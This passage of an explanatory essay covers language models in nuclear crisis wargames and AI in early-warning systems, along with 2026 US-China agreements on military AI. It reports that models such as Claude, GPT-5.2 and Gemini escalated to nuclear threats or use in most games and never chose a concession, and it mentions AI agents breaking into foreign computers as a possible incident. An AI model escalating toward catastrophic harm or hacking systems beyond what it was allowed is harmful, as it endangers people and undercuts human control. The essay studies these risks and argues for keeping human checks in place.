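At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. This probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because some of the steps above that level are threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic nuclear threat and explained that this stayed "below actual nuclear use". GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident after choosing a lower step. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

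None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when games had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's scale was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and 900 (above a threat of strategic nuclear attack) in games with one. If the effect is real, a model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure could give very different advice in a crisis. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. There were also only 12 games with a deadline and nine without.

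In the result closest to a warning staff's work, the models often identified danger signs but still predicted restraint. One turn before a deadline, Claude was close to winning and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Israeli officers similarly relied on Hamas's past restraint before its 2023 attack, so a model may not correct this kind of mistake.

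Other 2026 studies address gaps in Payne's work. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* gives models the same briefings and options that human participants received in crisis exercises, providing the human comparison that Payne's games lack. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran every game in English, and examines whether a language's cultural associations could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that rewording a prompt, or running it again, can change a model's decision. To check for this, a headquarters could ask its model the same question in ten wordings. If six answers recommend a deployment and four recommend waiting, staff should give the advice little weight.

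All these games are weak evidence about warning systems that staff use. Most warning software counts vehicles or flags unusual traffic and does not choose between war and surrender. When a headquarters uses a language model, officers read its summary and can reject it, though they may trust it too much. Payne's models played to win, and at least one scenario included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

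A better experiment would put teams of officers through the same set of developing crises, half with an AI warning tool and half without. Some of the crises would lead to an attack, and others would be exercises or bluffs. Researchers would record how long each team waited, which checks it ordered and which actions it took that the opponent could see. This would directly test whether faster warning leads to better checking or to earlier deployments.

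### Ways to preserve time

The safest first response to a warning is one the opponent can't see and leaders can reverse. Phua suggests that governments distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness measures, visible military movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Before acting, leaders would ask whether a response is visible, whether they could reverse it, and whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo or narrows their later options.

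The decision rule gives each kind of response its own threshold. The figures here are invented and use the same scale as before.

| Response | Loss averted | Direct cost | Expected cost of the opponent's reaction | Worth it if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alert | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
| Recalling staff from leave | 50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Visible troop deployment | 100 | 5 | 3 | 8% |
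| Public pledge to defend an ally | 150 | 8 | 10 | 12% |

With a 7.4% chance of attack, leaders should issue the alert and recall staff but leave the troops where they are. If the next day's satellite image confirms the warning, the chance rises to about 42%, which easily justifies deploying them. The US and South Korean command made a similar choice after North Korea's nuclear test in 2009.

Waiting has its own risks. If troops need five days to reach the border and an attack may be four days away, they could arrive late even if they leave at once. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. Governments can reduce this risk by shortening the slow steps in advance, for example by storing equipment near the border in quiet times, when moving it is less likely to alarm anyone.

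Leaders can best use the time by confirming the warning with an independent sensor. A satellite that detects a missile's heat and a radar that tracks its flight are unlikely to produce the same error, unless one AI model processes the data from both. Armed forces that add AI to nuclear warning should therefore keep at least one route from sensor to commander that bypasses the model used for the others.

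A hotline lets leaders ask the other side what is happening. It works best after an accident, when both sides want to clear up a mistake. It is less useful before a planned attack because the attacker can lie, as Russia did when it announced a withdrawal nine days before invading Ukraine. Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket.

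Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer wants all nuclear-armed states to join the agreement, or at least make their own declarations. Some may not want to. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

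A promise to keep a human in control rules out a machine launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that person time to decide or a second source of evidence. The promise would still be kept if a president had six minutes to decide and the only evidence of an attack was a false alarm.

### The US-China talks on AI

The United States and China have moved quickly since September 2026, mostly through spoken agreements. They held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's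 foreign ministry confirmed both plans.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that Donald Trump and Xi would advance it in Shenzhen the following week (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After that meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement on military AI, which he described in two ways (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). One version requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other requires it only for the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would exclude most of the reconnaissance and targeting software that armed forces already use.

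VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quote is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

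The incident channel may not help much in a military crisis either. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One of the experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Even then, a channel designed for AI failures might not be suited to questions about troop movements.

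Ordinary military contacts are closer to what a warning officer needs. US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreements within the US administration have slowed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
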